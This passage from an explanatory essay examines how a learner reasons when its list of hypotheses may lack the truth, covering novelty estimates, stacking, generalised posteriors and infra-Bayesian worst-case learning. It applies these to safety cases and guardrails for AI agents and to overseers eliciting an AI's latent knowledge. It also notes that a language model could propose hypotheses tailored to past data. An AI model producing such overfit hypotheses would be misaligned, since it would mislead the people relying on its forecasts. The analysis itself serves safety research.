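The inspector has to choose this prior after seeing the results, so she may be tempted to pick one that favours her new hypothesis. Wenmackers and Romeijn suggest using objective information where it exists, such as how often strips are contaminated in general. They also accept that the resulting probabilities are conditional on the list containing the true hypothesis. That may be enough for an inspector, but a harm bound is valid only if the list does contain it.

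*New Theory about Old Evidence* left open how the procedure behaves in the long run. *On the Truth-Convergence of Open-Minded Bayesianism* (2021) shows that the procedure loses the standard Bayesian guarantee that the learner's predictions will approach those of the true hypothesis once that hypothesis is on the list. They may fail to do so if the learner keeps adding false hypotheses made to fit past data.

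Suppose a fair coin has landed in a particular sequence over 20 tosses, and somebody proposes that the coin was bound to produce exactly that sequence and then a head. The sequence has a probability of about one in a million under the fair-coin hypothesis and 1 under the new one. Even with a prior of 1%, the new hypothesis is favored by about 10,000 to one. The next toss has a 50% chance of refuting it, but somebody can then propose another. A language model that suggests hypotheses after seeing the data could easily produce a stream of hypotheses like this.

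The paper's fix is to give a new hypothesis no credit for fitting old data. The learner sets the hypothesis's likelihood on past observations equal to the probability the learner had given them, so the hypothesis starts at its prior and gains probability only by predicting new observations well. This protects against hypotheses made to fit the old data, but the inspector can no longer quickly conclude that the strips are contaminated. With a prior of 1%, the odds would start at about 99 to 1 against contamination, and each further positive test would multiply the odds in favor of it by five. She would need three more positive tests before contamination became the more likely explanation.

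### Estimating the chance of something new

If cases keep arriving from the same source, we can estimate how often something new will turn up. *Predicting the unpredictable* (Zabell, 1992) discusses this as the sampling of species problem. An ecologist who has caught thousands of butterflies wants to know the chance that the next one belongs to a species not yet in the collection.

I. J. Good published a simple estimate in 1953, and credited the idea to Alan Turing:

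chance that the next case is of a new kind ≈ (number of kinds seen exactly once) / (number of cases)

Suppose a company has 10,000 incident reports, and 30 kinds of incident appear exactly once. The estimated chance that the next report describes a new kind is 30 / 10,000, or 0.3%. This is the fraction of reports whose kind appears in no other report. If the reports are independent and come from an unchanging source, the next report is about as likely to describe a new kind as a randomly chosen existing report is to describe a kind found in none of the others.

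A Dirichlet process is a Bayesian model that allows for new kinds without limit. After n cases, of which n_j were of kind j, its predictions are

P(new kind) = c / (n + c)  and  P(kind j) = n_j / (n + c)

where the designer chooses the number c. With c = 1, the chance of a new kind after 99 cases is 1%. Schipper (2024), in *Predicting the Unpredictable under Subjective Expected Utility*, traces the rule with c = 1 to Augustus De Morgan in 1838, and explains the general version with an urn. The urn starts with one black ball of weight c. Whenever you draw a coloured ball, you put it back with another of the same colour. Whenever you draw the black ball, you put it back with a ball of a colour not yet in the urn.

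With c fixed, the chance of a new kind depends only on the number of cases. With c = 1, it is 1% after 99 cases, whether they were all identical or all different. This is unreasonable if the variety of cases should inform the estimate. One remedy is to estimate c from the data. Among 10,000 reports, a model with c = 1 predicts about one kind seen exactly once, while c = 30 predicts about 30. With c = 30, the chance of a new kind is 30 / 10,030, which agrees with the Good–Turing estimate of 0.3%.

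Another remedy is to add a second parameter, d, between 0 and 1, so that the chance of a new kind rises with the number of kinds already seen. If n cases have produced k kinds, the chance that the next case is a new kind is (c + d × k) / (n + c). With c = 1, d = 0.5 and 20 kinds in 99 cases, that chance is 11%, compared with 1% when d = 0.

Schipper proves that all these models satisfy reverse Bayesianism. For example, if one kind of incident has occurred 40 times and another 10 times, a Dirichlet process assigns the first kind four times the probability of the second, before and after a new kind turns up. The rule works here because the model assumes that a new kind carries no information about how the old ones compare, an assumption that failed in the surprise party example.

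### Unknown objects

A learner may also be unsure how many objects there are and which observations come from the same object. Three blips on a radar screen could be three aircraft, or two aircraft and a false echo. Brian Milch, Stuart Russell and colleagues designed the programming language BLOG (2005) for such problems. A BLOG program can include a probability distribution over the number of objects. Its possible worlds can then contain different objects, which makes it an open-universe model.

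Suppose an urn contains either one ball or two, with equal probability, and each ball is equally likely to be blue or green. You draw a ball and put it back ten times, and see blue every time. With one ball, the probability of this is 0.5. With two balls, it is just over 0.25, because both are blue one time in four and ten blue draws are very unlikely otherwise. The odds are therefore about two to one that there is only one ball, even though you never saw more than one ball at a time and can't tell them apart.

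The program can infer a ball that nobody listed, but it can't infer a mouse, because its author declared that the urn contains balls and that balls have colours, and every possible world follows that declaration. The open-universe assistance games described earlier have a similar limit. The assistant can add goals during a conversation, but it still treats everything it adds as a goal.

### What an estimate of novelty leaves out

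A cautious company with 10,000 incident reports could assume that every new kind of incident is harmful. It could then estimate that the chance of the next incident doing harm in a new way is at most 0.3%, which is more definite than anything the inspector got from her catch-all.

But the estimate covers only how often new kinds of incident appear, not how bad they are. If a new kind costs £10,000, the 0.3% chance adds an average of £30 per incident. If it costs £1 billion, the same chance adds £3 million. We can't tell from the old reports which is closer, because none of them describes the new kind. Karni and Vierø (2016) extend their theory to people who expect to discover consequences they can't yet imagine, and assign a utility to those consequences. The theory derives this utility from a person's choices, so it represents the person's attitude to the unknown and isn't evidence about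 how much harm the unknown would do.

A low estimate is also compatible with rare disasters. A kind of incident that makes up one in 100,000 reports has a 90% chance of being absent from the first 10,000. The estimate also applies only while the source of the reports stays the same. An AI agent that starts taking actions nobody has tried is a new source, and the old reports may not help much in predicting the incidents it will cause.

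The estimated chance of a new kind of incident depends on how the company classifies its reports. If it classifies them by the part that failed, 30 kinds may appear only once. If it classifies the same reports by part and cause, 300 may appear only once, and the estimate rises from 0.3% to 3%.

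## Inference and decision rules that do not need a true hypothesis

A learner can reserve probability for hypotheses nobody has stated, but until somebody states them, it must work with a list that may not include the true one. Some learning and decision rules still have guarantees in that case, but most of these are about predictions or average rewards. A safety case, which is an argument that a system is safe enough to use, needs a limit on harm.

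### Closed, complete and open problems

The statisticians José Bernardo and Adrian Smith sorted problems by how the truth relates to the list of models. *Frequentist Oracle Properties of Bayesian Stacking Estimators* (2024) explains their three settings:

- M-closed: one of the listed models is true, but nobody knows which.
- M-complete: somebody can conceive of the true model but can't put it on the list, for example because it is too complex.
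- M-open: nobody can conceive of the true model, so nobody can list it.

The paper adds that statisticians don't entirely agree on how to define M-complete and M-open.

The harm bound assumes an M-closed problem, and the bandit with 1,024 strings is one. A real chemical plant is M-complete at best, because engineers can imagine a full physical description of it but couldn't write one down or compute with it. Reward inference is M-complete if a person's wishes have a full description that the designer can't supply, and M-open if nobody could say what such a description would look like. In eliciting latent knowledge, the search for a reporter is M-closed if the set of reporters contains an honest one. If the AI's model has no variables that people would recognise, the overseers face an M-open problem.

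Ordinary Bayesian model averaging weights each model's predictions by its posterior probability and assumes the M-closed setting. *On the Improvement of Predictive Modeling Using Bayesian Stacking* (2024) notes that the standard software makes this assumption by default. In the other two settings, the average ends up relying on the closest model, as Berk's theorem implies.

### Giving the data less weight

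Bayes' rule has a second justification that doesn't require any hypothesis to be true. Jewson describes the posterior as the best compromise between fitting the data and staying close to the prior. Among all ways q of spreading belief over the hypotheses, it is the one that minimises

average over q of [ −log P(D | h) ] + KL(q ‖ prior)

The first term measures how badly the hypotheses fit, and the second measures how far q has moved from the prior. Suppose the prior is 0.8 that the coin is fair and 0.2 that it is loaded, and it lands heads three times. Keeping the prior gives a total of 1.73 nats, because "fair" fits poorly. Moving all belief to "loaded" gives 1.93, because that is far from the prior. The ordinary posterior, 0.41 on "fair" and 0.59 on "loaded", gives the minimum, 1.40.

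Someone who distrusts the model can change this compromise. Multiplying the first term by a number w, called the learning rate, gives a generalised posterior:

P_w(h | D) ∝ P(h) × P(D | h)^w

With w below 1, the data count for less. For the robot that sometimes injures people, 100 typical jobs gave odds of 1.7 billion to one in favour of hypothesis A, which understates injuries a hundredfold. With w = 0.1, the odds are only about 8 to 1, and the learner predicts an injury rate of 0.22% instead of 0.01%, closer to the true 1%. But after 1,000 jobs with the same w, the odds are again 1.7 billion to one and the prediction is again 0.01%. A fixed learning rate delays the overconfidence without changing which hypothesis the learner ends up favouring. It also can't supply a missing hypothesis, because a hypothesis with zero prior probability keeps zero probability whatever power we raise the likelihood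 to.

A lower learning rate works better when the model has the right answer but the wrong amount of noise. The laboratory that assumed a standard deviation of 1 gram, when the true figure was 5, could set the learning rate w to 1/25. Its 95% interval would then be five times wider and contain the true weight about 95% of the time. Jewson warns that a single rate can't in general correct the intervals for every parameter of a model.

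The data also don't readily show which learning rate to use. *Predictive performance of power posteriors* (2024) proves that the rate makes no meaningful difference to predictions in moderate or large samples. After 10,000 weighings, the laboratory would wrongly expect the next reading to scatter by almost exactly 1 gram with either rate, because nearly all the predicted scatter comes from the assumed noise. *When can a posterior predictive check identify the learning rate?* (2026) shows that in a standard Gaussian model, one proposed check can't distinguish between learning rates at all.

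### Replacing the likelihood

Jewson also describes replacing the negative log-likelihood with another loss, a score for how badly a hypothesis does on the data. The hypotheses then don't need to be complete probability models, and the designer can score them on what matters. Many of these losses limit how much an outlier, such as a faulty reading, can distort an estimate.

For safety, though, the outlier may be the event that matters most. Suppose the robot's designer scores only predictions of injury, using squared error. After 100 jobs with one injury, A has a total loss of 0.9998, still slightly better than the 1.0000 of B, which overstates injuries twofold. This is because, under squared error, A's forecast of 1 in 10,000 is only slightly worse than B's forecast of 1 in 50 when an injury happens.

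The scale of a loss is also arbitrary. The two hypotheses remain almost equally probable under these losses, but if the designer multiplies the losses by a million, the learner becomes practically certain of A. Jewson therefore says that the scale needs calibrating, and that a new loss by itself doesn't guarantee meaningful uncertainty.

### Stacking

Stacking, which David Wolpert introduced in 1992, combines models according to how well they predict together. Each model predicts each observation y_i after learning from all the others, and the analyst chooses the weights that maximise

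Σ_i log [ Σ_k weight_k × P(y_i | the other data, model k) ]

Bayesian averaging weights models by their posterior probability of being true, whereas stacking chooses the weights that make the combined prediction most accurate. If a coin is fair but the only hypotheses are that it lands heads 20% of the time and 80% of the time, the posterior keeps swinging from near-certainty in one hypothesis to near-certainty in the other. With enough data, stacking gives each a weight of about one half, so the combination correctly gives heads a probability of about one half, even though both hypotheses are false.

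For the robot, stacking would eventually give A a weight of about 86% and B about 14%. The combined injury rate would be 0.29%, which is about three and a half times too low instead of a hundred times too low. But this depends on injuries having occurred. If the first 100 jobs were half quick and half slow, and nobody was hurt, stacking would put all the weight on A.

*A Bayes interpretation of stacking for M-complete and M-open settings* (2016) shows that in M-complete problems, stacking approaches the choice a Bayesian would make as the amount of data grows. The proof doesn't extend to M-open problems, where nobody can say what the data should converge to, although people have used stacking there with good results. In either setting, stacking weights that suit past cases may work poorly for an action nobody has tried.

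### A guarantee for any data

One guarantee about ordinary Bayesian prediction needs no assumption about where the data come from. A Bayesian mixture predicts by averaging over its hypotheses. The argument that limited the universal prior's loss to K bits works for any such mixture. As *Memory-Based Meta-Learning on Non-Stationary Distributions* (2023) sets out, for any data x and any hypothesis h with prior weight w,

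−ln P(x | mixture) ≤ ln(1/w) − ln P(x | h)

The left side is the mixture's total loss, and the last term is the loss of h. The mixture's regret relative to h is the difference between the two, which is at most ln(1/w) regardless of the amount of data. With 1,024 equally weighted hypotheses, the total regret is at most about 6.9 nats.

The guarantee holds under misspecification because it is relative to the mixture's own members instead of the truth. For the same reason, it can't limit harm. A mixture of A and B with equal weights never loses more than 0.69 nats beyond what A loses. But over 1,000 jobs A loses about 36 nats more than the truth would, and the guarantee doesn't limit that loss.

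A mixture may give a disaster a low probability before it happens, even if one of its hypotheses predicts it. Suppose 1,024 equally weighted hypotheses have predicted a plant's past equally well. One of them now assigns an explosion a probability of 90%, and the rest assign it zero. The mixture's probability is 0.9 / 1,024, or about 0.09%. If the plant explodes, the mixture loses 6.9 nats more than the hypothesis that predicted the explosion, which is the most the guarantee allows. That loss is small over a million predictions, but here it all comes from one explosion. A cautious guardrail that kept all 1,024 hypotheses in its credible set would have put the risk at 90%.

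The guarantee also requires h to have positive weight, so it doesn't cover every member of an uncountable space. *Universality of Bayesian mixture predictors* (2016) reports that when such a space doesn't contain the truth, every Bayesian mixture may do much worse in the long run than some other predictor. The paper recommends using a model large enough to include the source of the data, which again assumes realizability.

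Comparable guarantees are harder to get for a learner that acts. Kosoy and Pathak (2026) say in *On the Computational Tractability of Robust Bandits* that a reinforcement learning agent, which learns from the rewards its actions bring, usually needs an infeasible amount of data to compete with the best of a set of strategies in an arbitrary environment.

### Hypotheses about part of the world

Infra-Bayesianism, which Vanessa Kosoy and Alexander Appel set out in 2020 in *Introduction To The Infra-Bayesianism Sequence*, allows a hypothesis to describe one regularity and leave the rest open. An ordinary hypothesis gives a probability to everything the learner might observe. An infra-Bayesian hypothesis instead uses a credal set, which is a set of probability distributions in place of a single one. The set is convex, so it contains every mixture of its members, and it includes its own boundary.

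In one infra-Bayesian example, every second bit of a sequence is 0. The other bits may follow no rule, or an adversary may choose them. An ordinary hypothesis must also assign probabilities to those bits, and will probably get them wrong. The infra-Bayesian hypothesis is the set of all distributions under which every second bit is 0, so it contains the true distribution whatever the other bits are.

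The agent then chooses the plan with the highest worst-case expected value:

value of a plan = lowest expected reward under any distribution in the credal set

Suppose the agent can bet on each of 100 bits or decline, winning a point for each correct bet and losing one for each wrong bet. On the 50 predictable bits, betting on 0 always wins. On each of the others, any definite bet loses in the worst case, so the agent declines. It is certain to earn 50 points even though it knows nothing about half the sequence.

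In AXRP's *Infra-Bayesian Physicalism with Vanessa Kosoy* (2022), the interviewer Daniel Filan asks what we would lose by averaging over the set. An example in *What is Inadequate about Bayesianism for AI Alignment* suggests an answer. Omega asks Bob one of two yes-or-no questions, and each answer is equally likely to be yes or no. Bob wins $1.10 if he bets correctly and loses $1 if he doesn't. Omega can predict both the truth and Bob's answers, and asks a question that Bob will get wrong whenever there is one. Bob would be right about both questions only a quarter of the time, so he loses an average of 47.5 cents per round.

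Averaging over the credal set gives a single distribution, and under any single distribution one answer to Omega's question is at least as likely as the other. So if Bob assumes that his bet doesn't affect the truth, some bet always looks worth at least 5 cents. An infra-Bayesian agent keeps the whole set, which includes distributions under which Omega picks the question the agent will get wrong. Every way of betting loses money under one of these distributions, so the agent declines to bet.

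Bayesian learners can sometimes find a partial pattern too. Lattimore, Hutter and Gavane proved in *Universal Prediction of Selected Bits* (2011) that a version of Solomonoff's predictor whose probabilities add up to one eventually predicts the regular bits, even if the other bits are uncomputable. According to *Performance guarantees in classical learning theory and infra-Bayesianism*, nobody knows whether this still holds if the regular bits are only probably 0. The essay also notes that a predictor may succeed where an agent choosing actions would fail.

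### How much realizability remains

An infra-Bayesian learner starts with a class of these hypotheses, often called laws, and has to learn which one it can rely on. Kosoy (2024), in *Imprecise Multi-Armed Bandits*, defines regret for this setting. If V\* is the best worst-case value per round under the true law, then after T rounds

regret = T × V\* − expected total reward

In the betting example, V\* averages half a point per bit. If every other bit happened to be 1, an agent that knew this would earn 100 points, but an agent that earned 50 points would still have no regret.

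Kosoy and Pathak state explicitly that the class must contain a true law, so the theory still requires a weaker form of realizability. If one in a thousand of the "predictable" bits is 1, the law that they are all 0 is false, and the guarantee that depended on it no longer applies. A law that at least 99% of them are 0 would still hold.

The designer needs a law that is both true and informative. The law "anything can happen" is always true, but its worst case is the worst outcome imaginable, so a guarantee based on it is useless. Even so, a true and informative law is much easier to supply than a complete true description, and a designer could supply one in M-complete problems, where the list of hypotheses contains no complete true description.

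Such a law can even protect an agent in an environment that the law only partly describes. *Performance guarantees in classical learning theory and infra-Bayesianism* illustrates this with an agent that loses a point whenever it takes a bad action, and that takes the bad action for as long as its observations follow one particular pattern. If all the agent's hypotheses make the pattern very unlikely, this behavior hardly affects its expected score, so a guarantee based on those hypotheses allows it. But the agent loses a point every round in an environment that does produce the pattern.

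Suppose the pattern is a 0 at every position divisible by a square greater than 1, such as 4 or 9, and a 1 everywhere else, and that the agent loses a point for each 1. The agent's class includes the law "every fourth and every ninth bit is 0". Under this law, an adversary can make an agent without the habit lose at most 0.67 points per round, by showing a 1 at the other two-thirds of positions. If the agent has the habit, the adversary can produce the pattern instead. About 61% of its bits are 1s, and it also triggers the bad action, so the agent loses 1.61 points per round. An agent with low regret under this law therefore can't have the habit, even though the law leaves out most of the pattern's rule.

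### The price of pessimism

*Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues, 2026) presents the first working infra-Bayesian reinforcement learner, for simple problems without changing states. In one experiment, an agent chooses between two arms of a gambling machine, which give one point 30% and 70% of the time. In a risky world, the 70% arm also sometimes takes away 1,000 points. The Bayesian agent has a prior probability that the world is risky, while the infra-Bayesian agent plans for the worse of the two kinds of world.

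| Share of worlds that are risky | Agent | Runs with a catastrophe | Median regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | Infra-Bayesian | 4% | 9.6 |
| 99% | Bayesian, prior of 99% | 4% | 9.6 |
| 99% | Bayesian, prior of 1% | 65% | 609.6 |
| 1% | Infra-Bayesian | 0% | 39.6 |
| 1% | Bayesian, prior of 1% | 1.5% | 0.4 |

The infra-Bayesian agent did as well as a Bayesian with the right prior and far better than one with a very wrong prior. In mostly safe worlds, it typically lost as much as if it had chosen the worse arm 99 times. The experiment tests protection against a bad prior, not a missing hypothesis, because both agents' hypotheses included safe and risky worlds.

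Planning for the worst can also prevent learning. In *Against Radical Credal Imprecision*, the philosopher Susanna Rinard objects that if people with no evidence spread their belief over the whole range from 0 to 1, they can't learn from experience in some cases. Suppose an urn contains either only green balls or equal numbers of green and red, and your credal set includes every prior between 0 and 1 for "only green". Ten green draws multiply the odds of "only green" by 1,024 under each prior, but the set still contains every positive value of the odds, as it did before the draws. A narrower initial set avoids this, but you have to justify its limits.

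*Performance guarantees in classical learning theory and infra-Bayesianism* describes a problem for an agent that assumes the worst its laws allow. Suppose the agent has learned that a hot stove burns. When the rain stops, it takes this as a trick to make it touch the stove. Then it finds a coin, and so much has gone well that none of its laws can explain it. The agent has no plan for that case and might touch the stove after all. The essay considers adding laws that limit the average harm from unexplained events, but finds no workable way to specify the averaging period. It concludes that the agent probably needs a very broad class of detailed laws, which makes the weaker form of realizability harder to satisfy than it first seems.

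A reply in *Infra-Bayesianism with Vanessa Kosoy*, an online discussion, defends worst-case reasoning as a mathematical way to express the desire for a provable lower bound on an agent's performance. That is a good reason to calculate the worst case, but whether an agent should also act on it depends on how much useful work the agent would give up. In mostly safe worlds, the gambling agent gave up most of its possible advantage.

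### What can be computed

Kosoy and Pathak give an efficient algorithm for one family of these problems, in which rewards and laws are linear and the sets of possible actions and outcomes are balls. Its regret grows roughly as the square root of the number of rounds, so with a hundred times as many rounds, the average regret per round falls to about a tenth.

Small changes make the problem NP-hard, which means that a fast general method for it would also give fast methods for many problems thought to have none. This happens if the outcomes form a simplex (the set of all probability distributions over a finite list) instead of a ball, or if the actions form a general shape with flat sides. In both cases, finding the best action is hard even for an agent that already knows the true law. Kosoy and Pathak also construct a case in which finding the best action is easy but learning the law is hard.

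The algorithm records the average outcomes it has seen and at first assumes that the range of possible outcomes extends little beyond them. It picks the action with the best worst case in that range, and widens the range when an outcome falls outside it. Because the learner is optimistic about the range, it may discover that an action is dangerous by taking it. It can still achieve low regret if each mistake causes a limited loss. Neither classical nor infra-Bayesian learning theory has a good account of traps, which are actions with irreversible consequences.

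### Which guarantee a safety case needs

The rules protect against different failures:

| Rule | What it guarantees | What has to be true |
|---|---|---|
| Harm bound from a credible set | A limit on the probability of harm from each action | The true theory is on the list, and its prior is not too small for the chosen α |
| Posterior with a lower learning rate | At best, realistic uncertainty about which hypothesis is closest | The learning rate suits the way the model is wrong |
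| Stacking | In the long run, predictions close to those of the best weighted combination | New cases come from the same source as old ones |
| Bayesian mixture | Total log loss at most ln(1/w) above that of a member with weight w | Nothing about the data |
| Infra-Bayesian learner | Average reward that approaches the best worst-case value | A listed law holds, and the learner can recover from its mistakes |

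A safety case for an action that could cause a catastrophe needs a limit that holds the first time the system takes the action. The harm bound provides one, and a credal set can too if somebody has established the law before the system acts. Good average predictions and low regret don't provide such a limit.

Suppose the robot's engineers can show from its speed, its weight and the layout of the room that at most 2% of jobs could injure somebody. The credal set contains every distribution with an injury rate of up to 2%, so the worst-case risk is 2% on the first job and on the thousandth. The true rate of 1% is within this bound, and the engineers don't need to know how many jobs are quick or slow. A guardrail that allows a worst-case risk of at most 0.1% would stop this robot, while one that used the posterior after 100 jobs would let it run. But even if the true rate were 0.01%, the guardrail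 using the 2% bound would still stop the robot until the engineers could prove a lower bound.
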